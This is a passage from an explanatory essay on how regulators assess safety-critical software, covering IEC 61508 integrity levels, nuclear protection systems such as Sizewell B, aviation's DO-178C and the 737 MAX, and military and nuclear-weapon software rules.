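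By 2011 proof tools had improved, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without them, an assessor can say that a proof raises the probability of perfection, but not by how much.

In the same article they rejected a common reading of their earlier work, that no one can ever justify claiming fewer than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available, and it changes over time. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, though such tests leave doubt mainly about the simulator and whatever decides which answers count as correct. Requirements had also become stricter. Britain's Sizewell B reactor had needed a protection system that failed no more than once in 10 million demands, while the figure for a proposed successor was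 once in a billion.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli saw two options, neither of which they found very appealing. Regulators could relax the requirement until tests could verify it, or keep it and stop expecting experiments to demonstrate it. Aviation kept its requirement. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased the aviation position as demanding a very low failure probability and then, since nobody can prove it in practice, certifying the software by some other, insufficient method. They admitted that some people called this a caricature. They also reported that others used arguments like theirs to defend the practice, reasoning that if no one can demonstrate the probability, regulators are right not to insist on it being demonstrated. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, was still asking what regulators should make of expensive safety analyses that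 are "so often wrong".

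## What the rules require of industrial and nuclear control software

Regulators had no way to measure software reliability to the level they wanted, so for most industrial plant they rely on IEC 61508, a standard first published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in 1998. It covers safety equipment containing electronics or software, and the makers of machinery, railway signals and chemical plant have derived their own standards from it. IEC 61508 sets a numerical target for a whole safety function, from sensor to valve, but it treats the hardware and software in that function differently.

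### From a hazard to a target

A company that follows the standard first studies what can go wrong in the plant. For example, a vessel may receive gas through a feed pipe, with an ordinary control system keeping the pressure steady. The company estimates that this system will fail and let the pressure climb about once in ten years. A mechanical relief valve then vents the gas 99 times out of 100, so the vessel would rupture about once in 1,000 years.

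The standard leaves the tolerable rupture rate to the company and its regulator. Suppose they will tolerate only one rupture in 200,000 years. The plant then needs a further safety function that fails no more than once in 200 demands. The engineers specify that a shutdown valve in the feed pipe must close within ten seconds of the pressure passing 12 bar.

The target determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades that each carry a range of failure rates and a set of development methods:

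| SIL | Functions needed at most once a year: dangerous failures per demand | Functions needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The shutdown valve acts rarely, so the middle column applies and the function is SIL 2. The right-hand column would apply to a function that limits the speed of a robot working beside people. The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year.

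### What the hardware has to show

For hardware, the engineers do a sum. If a part has λ dangerous failures a year that nothing reveals, and technicians test it every T years, a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average. The chance that the part is out of action when needed is therefore about λ × T / 2. With invented but realistic figures and a yearly test:

| Part | Hidden dangerous failures per year | Chance of failure on demand |
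|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Computer hardware | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Valve | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The total is 0.00605, which exceeds the target of 0.005. The valve accounts for most of the total, as is often the case. If technicians test the valve every six months, its share halves and the total falls to 0.00355, or about 1 in 280.

Because the failure rates used to calculate the total may be optimistic, IEC 61508 also limits the SIL that a designer can claim for a given arrangement of hardware, using two measures. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of faults that the hardware can have and still perform the function. It is zero for a single sensor, and one for three sensors that vote two out of three. The safe failure fraction is the share of failures that are either safe, or dangerous but detected by the equipment's own checks.

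If 100 failures of the sensor include 40 that cause a needless shutdown, 50 dangerous ones that the checks catch and 10 dangerous ones that they miss, its safe failure fraction is 90%. For complex parts, such as anything with a microprocessor, the standard's usual route gives these limits:

| Safe failure fraction | No fault tolerated | One fault tolerated | Two faults tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
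| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

A single sensor of this kind therefore barely qualifies for a SIL 2 function. The measure can improve without the sensor becoming any safer. If a design change caused another 100 false alarms for every 10 undetected dangerous failures, the fraction would rise to 95%. The 2010 edition added a second route, which uses failure data from the field instead.

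### What the software has to show

The sum for the shutdown valve has no line for software. IEC 61508 treats software failures as systematic, and its answer to systematic failures is to prescribe how people develop the program. Its software part lists methods and grades each one by SIL. For example:

| Method | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that run every statement | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
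| Tests that take every branch | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

A developer who omits a highly recommended method has to justify the omission to an assessor, who at SIL 4 must come from an independent organisation. The tables also list a few techniques as not recommended, such as using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. The IEC (2010) summary of the software part also lists requirements for compilers, test tools and anyone who later modifies the program.

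Software developed by the SIL 2 methods has a "systematic capability" of 2, meaning that engineers may use it in a SIL 2 function. Software can have this rating without anyone having observed that it fails less than once in 100 demands. An advisory annex explains how to use failure-free running as evidence, within the limits on testing that Littlewood and Strigini described, but most developers rely on the development methods instead.

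The 2010 edition still applies in December 2026, but the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the next edition. According to IEC, the new first part clarifies the difference between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability a product has achieved, and says more about the competence and independence of the people involved. The hardware part adds requirements on self-checks and common-cause failures. Voting on these two parts was due to close on 13 November 2026. IEC records that the software part reached the final-draft stage in June.

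### A valve that closes when its computer fails

The standard's methods reduce mistakes in the program, but the computer running it can still break. Designers handle this much as Robinson did with his railway signal, by making the dangerous state require a continuous supply of energy. A spring closes the shutdown valve unless compressed air holds it open, and an electrically operated pilot valve supplies that air only while it receives current from the computer. A cut wire, a lost air supply or a power failure therefore closes the shutdown valve. Engineers call this de-energise-to-trip.

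The computer must then stop the current whenever its checks suggest that it or its sensor is faulty. Industrial sensors commonly report a reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, with 4 representing zero pressure. A current of zero means that a wire has broken, so the program closes the valve. It can also reject a pressure reading that changes faster than the gas flow could cause, or one that has not changed at all for an hour, since real pressures always fluctuate slightly.

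Memory can fail too. A single flipped bit can change the stored pressure limit from 12 bar to 28, and the valve would then stay open at a pressure that bursts the vessel. The computer therefore repeatedly calculates a check value from the contents of its program memory and compares it with a stored value. It also tests its working memory by writing patterns and reading them back.

A frozen computer can't run any of these checks, so designers add a watchdog timer, a separate counter with its own clock that the program has to reset at short intervals. If half a second passes without a reset, the watchdog cuts the current to the valve. How well this works depends on where the programmer puts the reset instruction, because a routine that runs on a hardware timer may keep resetting the watchdog long after the part of the program that reads the pressure has stopped.

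All of this has to happen before the vessel bursts. Suppose it would burst 20 seconds after the pressure passes 12 bar, and the valve takes six seconds to close. With a sensor delay of half a second, two program cycles of a tenth of a second each and the half-second watchdog limit, the total is 7.2 seconds, within the specified ten.

These measures catch broken hardware and some software failures, such as a program that hangs, but not a program that runs on time and does the wrong thing. If an engineer specified 12 bar when the correct value was 10, the memory test will still pass, because it only checks that the stored value matches the one specified.

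Closing the valve at every sign of trouble also causes needless shutdowns, or false trips. Suppose that the sensor causes 0.018 of these a year, including those from faults that the checks detect, while the valve causes 0.015 and the computer 0.007. That comes to one false trip in 25 years for a single function, but two a year for a plant with fifty such functions. Each one stops production, and restarting a chemical plant carries its own risks. Frequent false trips also tempt operators to bypass the function. Voting among three sensors prevents many false trips but requires two more sensors.

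Some functions can't use de-energise-to-trip. A firefighting pump, for example, needs power to run, so its designers have to monitor the wiring and provide a backup power supply.

### Nuclear rules and the wall around the protection system

Reactor designers use their own standards. Outside the United States, the main one is IEC 61513, which covers a plant's instruments and controls as a whole. Its third edition, IEC (2026), replaces the 2011 edition and applies to both new plants and upgrades of old ones. Under it, IEC 60880 covers software for the functions that matter most to safety, such as tripping the reactor. It requires programs that run in a predictable order and time, checks by people who did not write the code, and an account of how the design limits common-cause failures. In the United States, IEEE 603 covers safety systems in general, and IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds criteria for computers.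 These standards focus on development quality and system structure, and don't assign the software a failure rate.

Criterion 24 of the American design criteria already required protection to be separated from control in relay systems, but this is harder with computers. Operators want to see the protection system's readings on the same screens as everything else, and a cable that carries readings out can also carry faults or an intruder's commands in. The usual solution is to let data flow only out of the protection system. When Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), assessed the European EPR reactor, it required changes so that network communications ran only from the protection system to other systems, and a justification for the few remaining hard-wired links.

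### What American regulators ask about shared mistakes

The Atomic Energy Commission had no settled rule in 1971 for a mistake shared by every channel. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), needed one once plants proposed to install identical software in all of them. It adopted a policy in 1993 and revised it in 2023. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains how its staff should apply the current version, which has four points:

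1. The applicant assesses whether the plant's defences can cope with common-cause failures in the digital system, in a depth that matches the risk.
2. The applicant analyses each such failure, using realistic assumptions about the plant, a risk-based approach, or both.
3. For each failure, the applicant shows that the design can reasonably prevent it or limit its effects, or that it adds little risk. If none of these is possible, the plant must have a diverse means of doing the job.
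4. The control room has displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions that the same failure is unlikely to disable, unless the applicant can show that another approach is equally safe.

The diverse means can be simpler than the system it backs up. It may perform a different function, and an operator may start it by hand if there is time. It need not meet the full standard for safety equipment if its quality is good enough.

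An applicant can also try to rule out a common-cause failure by testing every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program, but only very simple devices can pass. If three sensors can each give 4,096 different readings, there are about 69 billion combinations. Testing these at a thousand a second would take more than two years, without covering any sequences. The NRC also accepts that a watchdog timer may deal with some common-cause failures if it doesn't depend on the system's software and puts the equipment in its safe state.

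The guidance also covers systems that act when they should not. A fault that starts a reactor's safety equipment is not automatically safe. In one of the guidance's examples, a fault starts only one division of the emergency cooling while the screens show that all divisions have started. Operators may take longer to understand and correct this than if nothing had started.

The main change in 2023 was to allow risk-based arguments, including arguments for leaving out an automatic diverse backup. Calculating risk requires an estimate of how likely these failures are, but the same guidance states that traditional design analysis cannot predict this. An applicant can avoid the problem by assuming that the failure happens and showing that the consequences are tolerable. If the consequences are serious, the argument depends on a probability that the applicant will struggle to defend. The 1993 policy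 had also allowed some flexibility. The Commission had called part of its staff's proposal "highly prescriptive", as NRC later recalled, and had approved details such as hard-wired controls only as general guidance.

In December 2025, NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed replacing the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 in NRC regulations with the 2018 edition, which has a clause on common-cause failure. Only the clause's first sentence, which requires the design to address common-cause failures that could defeat a safety function, would bind applicants. The NRC would treat the methods that follow as guidance. A schedule from September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), gave 30 October 2026 as the expected date of the final rule.

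In November 2026 the NRC also asked for comments on draft guidance about upgrades that a plant may make without prior approval. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the draft removes wording that seemed to rule out replacing the reactor protection system without such approval. The guidance includes a "qualitative assessment" of common-cause failure, based on the design, the quality of development and operating experience. Because this assessment is less rigorous, the 2024 position accepted it as sufficient only for less important systems. The final text is worth checking for how much more an operator would have to show for a reactor trip system.

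### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, Britain's first pressurised-water reactor, started up in the mid-1990s and has two protection systems. A minister told Parliament that a computer-based primary system would guard against all faults and a non-computerised secondary system against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). The primary system has four channels. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* lists some of the quantities involved, from simple neutron measurements to a calculated margin against overheating the fuel. The secondary system does less and uses magnetic logic elements that run no program.

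Each system trips the reactor when two of its four channels vote to do so, so random hardware failures should almost never defeat it. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, reported that the limit on the reliability they could claim came from the common-cause failure rates that the analysts had assigned to each system, not from random failures. For the primary system, the obvious common cause was the software, which had no measured failure rate.

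The operator, Nuclear Electric, originally claimed that the primary system would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. This proved very hard to support. A review of the plant's safety analysis found that once in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulator accepted the system on that basis. Supporting the original figure by testing takes ten times as many failure-free demands as supporting the revised one.

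The lower figure was tolerable because there was a second system. Suppose a fault that requires a reactor trip occurs once in ten years. With a primary system that fails once in 1,000 demands, the reactor would fail to trip once in 10,000 years, which is far too often. Adding a secondary system that fails once in 10,000 demands would extend this to once in 100 million years, if the two fail independently. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 years, the primary system alone gives one failure in 10 million years. This is why the simpler secondary system did not have to cover the rare faults, which the computer could handle alone.

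The regulator required more than compliance with a standard before it would accept even 1 in 1,000. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectorate would not consent to the software's use until Nuclear Electric had produced an acceptable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In addition to the supplier's checks, Nuclear Electric had analysts use mathematical tools to compare the code with its specification, and check that the program in the memory chips matched the code they had analysed. Separate teams ran thousands of simulated emergencies.

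British practice still follows this pattern. ONR's current guide, *Computer Based Safety Systems*, has one main principle on the subject, which calls for two kinds of evidence. "Production excellence" means that the developers worked to a high standard, and "confidence-building measures" are independent checks of the finished product. A system can satisfy one without the other. For the Chinese-designed HPR1000 reactor, ONR recorded that the applicant had found significant shortfalls in the production excellence of its computer platform and had planned work to address them. In the same assessment, ONR judged that the hardware-based secondary system was adequately diverse.

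### Whether the prescribed methods work

The most serious criticism of IEC 61508 is that nobody has shown how much its methods reduce failures. The hardware target for SIL 3 is ten times stricter than for SIL 2. For software, moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 partly means testing every branch and using a more independent assessor, and no experiment has shown that this makes a program ten times more reliable. The table still makes it easy to assume that a SIL 3 program meets the SIL 3 rate.

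A British study group with experience of several industries took much the same view in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998). The group concluded that conformity with the standards of the time could not by itself confirm that a system was fit for its purpose. It also found that a safety case acceptable in one British industry might not be acceptable in another, which suggests that not everyone knew which evidence counted. It advised that safety cases should require no more than the "quite modest" reliability that people can demonstrate for software. It did not accept claims of extreme reliability that assumed two diverse programs would fail independently, which is a good argument for the unprogrammed backup at Sizewell B.

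It is reasonable to accept many of the methods without a statistical trial, because they block a known kind of mistake. For example, a program that never requests memory while running can't run out of it, and a test of every branch will execute code that other tests would have missed. A trial of the whole package would also be extremely expensive. Researchers would need several teams to write the same program at each SIL, since a single pair of programs might differ only because one team was better. Knight and Leveson had students write 27 versions, but professional teams working to SIL 3 would cost far more. Littlewood and colleagues considered that computers had been successful in safety-critical work, but warned that the operating record was far too short to show that any of these systems was free of dangerous faults.

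This reply justifies using the methods, but not reading a failure rate off the SIL table. It also doesn't help with errors in the requirements, which the study group thought generally had the most serious effects. Regulators are still looking for better evidence. ONR commissioned a review of 52 documents from nuclear power, aviation, medicine and other fields to compare how they give credit for software reliability. In the United States, the NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research* lists a 2025 report on judging safety cases for reactor protection, and a study of whether a structured hazard analysis could replace some of the diversity designers now build in. If the NRC accepted that substitution, plants would save the cost of a second system but depend more on the analysis having found every important mistake.

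## What the rules require of aviation and weapons software

An airliner in flight has no equivalent of a reactor trip, so the rules for its software depend on what a failure would do to the aircraft. The worse the effect, the more the manufacturer must do to find mistakes in the code. Rules for weapons software also depend on how much the software can do before a person or another device can stop it.

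### From a failure to a design assurance level

The main US rule for large aircraft is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness standards. Its current text comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024 and largely matches the European rule. The manufacturer lists the aircraft's functions and works out what would happen if each one stopped or malfunctioned. Each result is called a failure condition, and its severity sets a target for how often it may occur. For software, the severity also sets a design assurance level, a grade from A to E that determines how strictly developers must write and check the program.

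| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
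| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None set | E |

Engineers calculate these rates from hardware failures. For software, the FAA relies on "development assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes. As with the SILs in IEC 61508, a program's level therefore shows how strict its development process was, not how often it fails.

The 2024 revision deals largely with latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. If a backup valve has jammed, for instance, the aircraft may fly normally until the main valve fails too. Where two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must now show three things:

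1. Further fault tolerance is impractical.
2. Once the hidden failure is present, the remaining risk of catastrophe is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per hour.
3. The chance that the hidden failure is present is no more than 1 in 1,000.

If the backup valve jams once in 100,000 hours, mechanics would have to check it every 100 hours to meet the third condition, because the FAA multiplies the failure rate by the whole interval between checks, not half of it. The one-in-a-billion target still applies. A design that only just met the second and third conditions would reach 1 in 100 million, ten times the target, so the main valve could fail no more than once in a million hours.

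The FAA considers it impractical to calculate the probability of a jammed flight control. Manufacturers instead assume that the jam happens and show that the aircraft can still land. The chance that some further failure would prevent the landing must be no more than 1 in 1,000.

### What DO-178C asks of developers

RTCA, an American standards body, published DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way to comply, though not the only one. A developer who chooses it should meet every objective for the software's level. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives these totals:

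| Level | Objectives | Objectives with independence | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 | Every condition's separate effect on each decision |
| B | 69 | 21 | Both outcomes of each decision |
| C | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | 5 | No requirement |
| E | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

"With independence" means that someone other than the author checks the work. Level A has two more objectives than level B, but it requires an independent check for twelve more. Some other published counts of these objectives are three lower at levels A to D.

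Much of the work consists of tracing requirements. If an aircraft must not extend its flaps above 250 knots, for example, developers turn this into detailed requirements, such as how often to read the airspeed and what to do if two readings differ. They then link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. These links help them find requirements that still lack code, as well as code that has no requirement and may do something nobody asked for.

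The tests come from the requirements, and developers then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. In a NASA tutorial, Hayhurst (2001) explains that these tests can miss code the requirements never mentioned, and that measuring coverage reveals it. But checking only that every statement has run is a weak measure. In one of Hayhurst's examples, a single test runs every statement of a short program but would not reveal that the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and".

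### Testing a decision with three conditions

Level A therefore requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The expression "(A or B) and C" could control an aircraft's ground spoilers, the panels that rise after landing to remove the wing's lift. They should rise if either the aircraft's weight is on its wheels (A) or the wheels are spinning (B), and the pilot has armed the spoilers (C). Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage* shows that two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, give each condition both values and produce both outcomes. But a program with "and" in place of "or" would also pass both tests.

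MC/DC needs four tests:

| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers armed | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, tests 2 and 3 only in whether the wheels are spinning, and tests 1 and 4 only in the arming. In each pair, the outcome changes. Code with the mistaken "and" would fail test 1. Testing every combination would take eight tests here. For a decision with ten conditions, it would take 1,024, while MC/DC might need only eleven.

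If the programmer wrote "A or B, but not both" by mistake, the program would still pass all four of these tests, but it would keep the spoilers down in an ordinary landing, when there is weight on the wheels and the wheels are spinning. A test based on the requirements should include an ordinary landing and catch the mistake. This is a good reason to use coverage to check the tests, not to replace them.

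In a survey reported in Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant.

### Computers that switch themselves off

Diversity offers some protection against mistakes that get through these checks. In the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilots' sidesticks send electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces. Four computers can control the elevators, which raise and lower the nose. The computers are of two types, which come from different manufacturers and use different processors. Each computer also has two channels with separately written software. One channel gives commands and the other monitors them.

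If a computer's two channels disagree for long enough, it disconnects itself and another takes over. Switching off is safe only because another computer is ready. Each computer is fail-safe, and together they make the flight controls fail-operational. If all of them fail, the pilots still have a mechanical connection to the rudder and tailplane trim, which gives them some control while they try to restart the computers.

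As computers stop working, the aircraft can lose automatic protections, such as the one against stalling. The 2024 rules require an alert to the crew whenever such a change significantly affects how the aircraft handles.

Each of the Boeing 777's three main flight computers contains three different processors, all running programs compiled from the same source code. This diversity guards against faults in a processor or compiler, but not against a mistake in the shared code. Separately written programs wouldn't help either if the requirement itself was wrong, as it was on the 737 MAX.

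### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the wing met the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack, the engines produced extra lift and the pilot's control column felt too light. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, to push the nose down.

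MCAS was originally designed to work only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the acceleration were high. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, one false reading was now enough to make MCAS push the nose down.

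Boeing classified unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as a major failure condition. The rules allowed a failure of that class about once in 100,000 flight hours, and they prohibited single failures only where the result would be catastrophic. A design with one sensor was therefore acceptable if the classification was right.

The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the movement and counter it within about four seconds, using the trim switches on the control column. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the sensor failure that would cause the movement. A false sensor reading also set off a stall warning that shook the column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds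 to respond in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

On 29 October 2018 a replacement sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain raised it with the trim switches, and MCAS began again five seconds after he released them. This happened more than twenty times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as Boeing had advised after the first accident, but could not turn the manual trim wheel at high speed. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

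MCAS had done what Boeing specified. More thorough coverage of its code would not have helped, because a test based on the requirements would have confirmed that a high reading moved the stabiliser. A software defect did affect a related alert, which warned that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had meant the alert to be standard, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. But Boeing made the main mistakes before the code was written: the reliance on one sensor, the repeated activation and the assumption about the pilots.

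After the Lion Air accident, the FAA estimated that without a correction the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It still let the aircraft fly until three days after the Ethiopian accident. The corrected software, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and its action is limited so that the pilots can always overcome it with the column.

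Congress then told the FAA to pay more attention to pilot response times. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, manufacturers that rely on a crew's response should consult pilots and human-factors specialists to verify that pilots will recognise the problem and can act in time. They should also consider what happens if the crew does not respond as expected. The FAA still considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors, so manufacturers may assume the response succeeds if the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable. A hazard classification can therefore still depend on a judgement about pilots, though the manufacturer now has to do more to support it.

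### How much the software can do by itself

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, applies to everything from trucks to missiles. The testing company LDRA quotes the standard as stating that software reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware". The standard instead combines the severity of a possible accident with a software control category, which describes how much the software can do before something else can stop it. In the standard, "autonomous" refers only to this control over hardware, and the Pentagon has a separate policy on autonomous weapons.

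The result is a criticality index from 1 to 5, with 1 the most demanding:

| Software control category | What the software does | Index if the accident is catastrophic | Index if the accident is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no chance for anything else to intervene | 1 | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or gives warnings that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 |
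| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that need another step, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 |
| Influential | Supplies information for decisions, but no accident depends on a prompt response | 3 | 4 |
| No safety impact | Controls nothing dangerous | 5 | 5 |

A catastrophic accident is one that could cause a death, permanent total disability or at least $10 million of damage. Critical accidents include those that cause permanent partial disability or, according to Whitford's tutorial on the standard, losses of $1 million to $10 million.

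At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out thorough safety tests. At index 2 they may omit the code analysis, at index 3 they may also omit the design analysis, and at index 4 only safety testing is required. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives guidance on these tasks.

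Software that can launch a missile on its own has an index of 1, because it is autonomous and a false launch could kill people. The index may fall to 2 if the designers add independent safeguards, including a switch that an operator must close before the motor can ignite. This rewards a sensible design, but only if the operator and the other safeguards are in fact independent of the software.

Engineers also need a probability of software failure when they calculate the chance of an accident from combinations of failures. In a briefing on such calculations, Smith says the usual cautious choice is to set this probability to 1 unless analysis supports a lower figure. The calculated chance of an accident then depends on the other barriers.

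### Arming and cancelling a nuclear weapon

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119, 2020, amended 2022) sets more specific rules. It deals mainly with "critical signals", such as those that arm, launch or release a weapon. A "safing command" is a critical signal that returns the weapon to a state in which it cannot detonate.

If the software fails to pass on an arming signal, the manual treats this as a reliability problem and not generally a safety problem. But if an operator cancels the order and the cancellation does not get through, that is a safety problem. The rules for the two directions are therefore deliberately unequal:

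- The software may issue the final launch or release signal only after two distinct human actions that nobody could perform by accident. One action must be enough to cancel.
- Safing commands go ahead of all other messages. The software must try to send one after a relevant failure, even if the weapon is about to lose power anyway.
- Designers should avoid systems that need a person to act to prevent arming, such as one that begins arming a weapon unless somebody presses a switch.

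Each critical processor also needs a hardware watchdog timer. If the watchdog signals a fault, or the software detects an unauthorised change to its own code while running, the software must shut down in a controlled way and return to a safe state. The manual also suggests a small separate device that receives regular "keep alive" messages from the main processor and deactivates the critical functions if the messages stop. Like the backup at Sizewell B, such a device is simple enough to check thoroughly.

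Other rules protect against damaged data. If a program stored "safe" as 0 and "armed" as 1, one flipped bit would change one to the other. The manual therefore requires longer patterns, chosen so that even two flipped bits cannot turn one valid value into another. For the same reason as with strong links, the program also may not store a directly usable copy of the pattern that begins the arming process. It may assemble the pattern only after an operator acts, and must overwrite it once it has been sent.

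Developers may use commercial or open-source software only if they have the source code and have reviewed it to the level required for certification, though the requirements are somewhat looser for specialised operating systems. The manual's requirements are also less strict for equipment in buildings. Commercial software for essential facility systems can be exempt from the full criteria if it has been on sale for at least five years and is used as designed, though the programme office should still analyse whether it is suitable.

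### Two opposite failures of the Patriot

The safe state for a nuclear weapon is not detonating, but the safe state for a defensive missile is harder to define, as the US Army's Patriot system showed in two wars.

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery defending the area did not fire. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second, and one tenth has no exact binary form. The 24-bit value was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds, and the battery had been running for about 100 hours:

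0.000000095 × 10 × 3,600 × 100 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The radar predicted where the Scud would appear next and looked only there. The US General Accounting Office calculated that the error had shifted this area by 687 metres, so the system rejected the real missile as a false detection. The mathematician Robert Skeel pointed out in 1992 that the error would mostly have cancelled out if the whole program had used the same conversion. An earlier improvement had corrected only some parts of the program.

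The designers had expected the Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours at a time. Israeli users reported the drift two weeks before the attack, and the Army warned units against "very long" running times without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

In 2003 Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March a battery near the border between Iraq and Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. A British inquiry found its criteria for classifying missiles too broad, and the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working. In April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

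A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. Allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties with about 60 Patriot units deployed. That gave perhaps millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a very rare mistake could be expected to kill someone. Under *MIL-STD-882E*, having a human operator can justify a less demanding category for the software, but an operator who has learned to accept the software's judgement provides little independent protection.

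Holding fire would have saved the aircrews shot down by Patriot missiles in 2003, but at Dhahran in 1991 people died because a Patriot battery failed to fire. No default protects both friendly aircraft and the people below, so the system has to identify its target correctly. In this respect it is closer to an aircraft's flight controls than to a bomb's safety switches, which can default to preventing detonation.

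### Who approves the software, and what outsiders can see

A civil regulator certifies airliners, although the FAA lets some of the manufacturer's employees make many of the findings on its behalf. The military approves its own weapons. Under *MIL-STD-882E*, the programme manager can accept lower risks, while the service's senior acquisition official decides whether to accept the highest. For nuclear weapon systems, a branch of the Air Force Safety Center decides which rules apply, approves the verification plan and judges whether the software complies.

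The Air Force requires more separation between developers and checkers than DO-178C does. Under DO-178C, a programmer's colleague can often serve as the independent checker. For the most critical nuclear software, the Air Force requires a verification organisation with its own management, funding and technical staff. This organisation also looks for sabotage, and keeps its findings and test procedures from the developers. A memorandum from the Department of the Air Force (2023) also required ground-launched missile systems to prevent any one operator from sending the authorisation and launch command.

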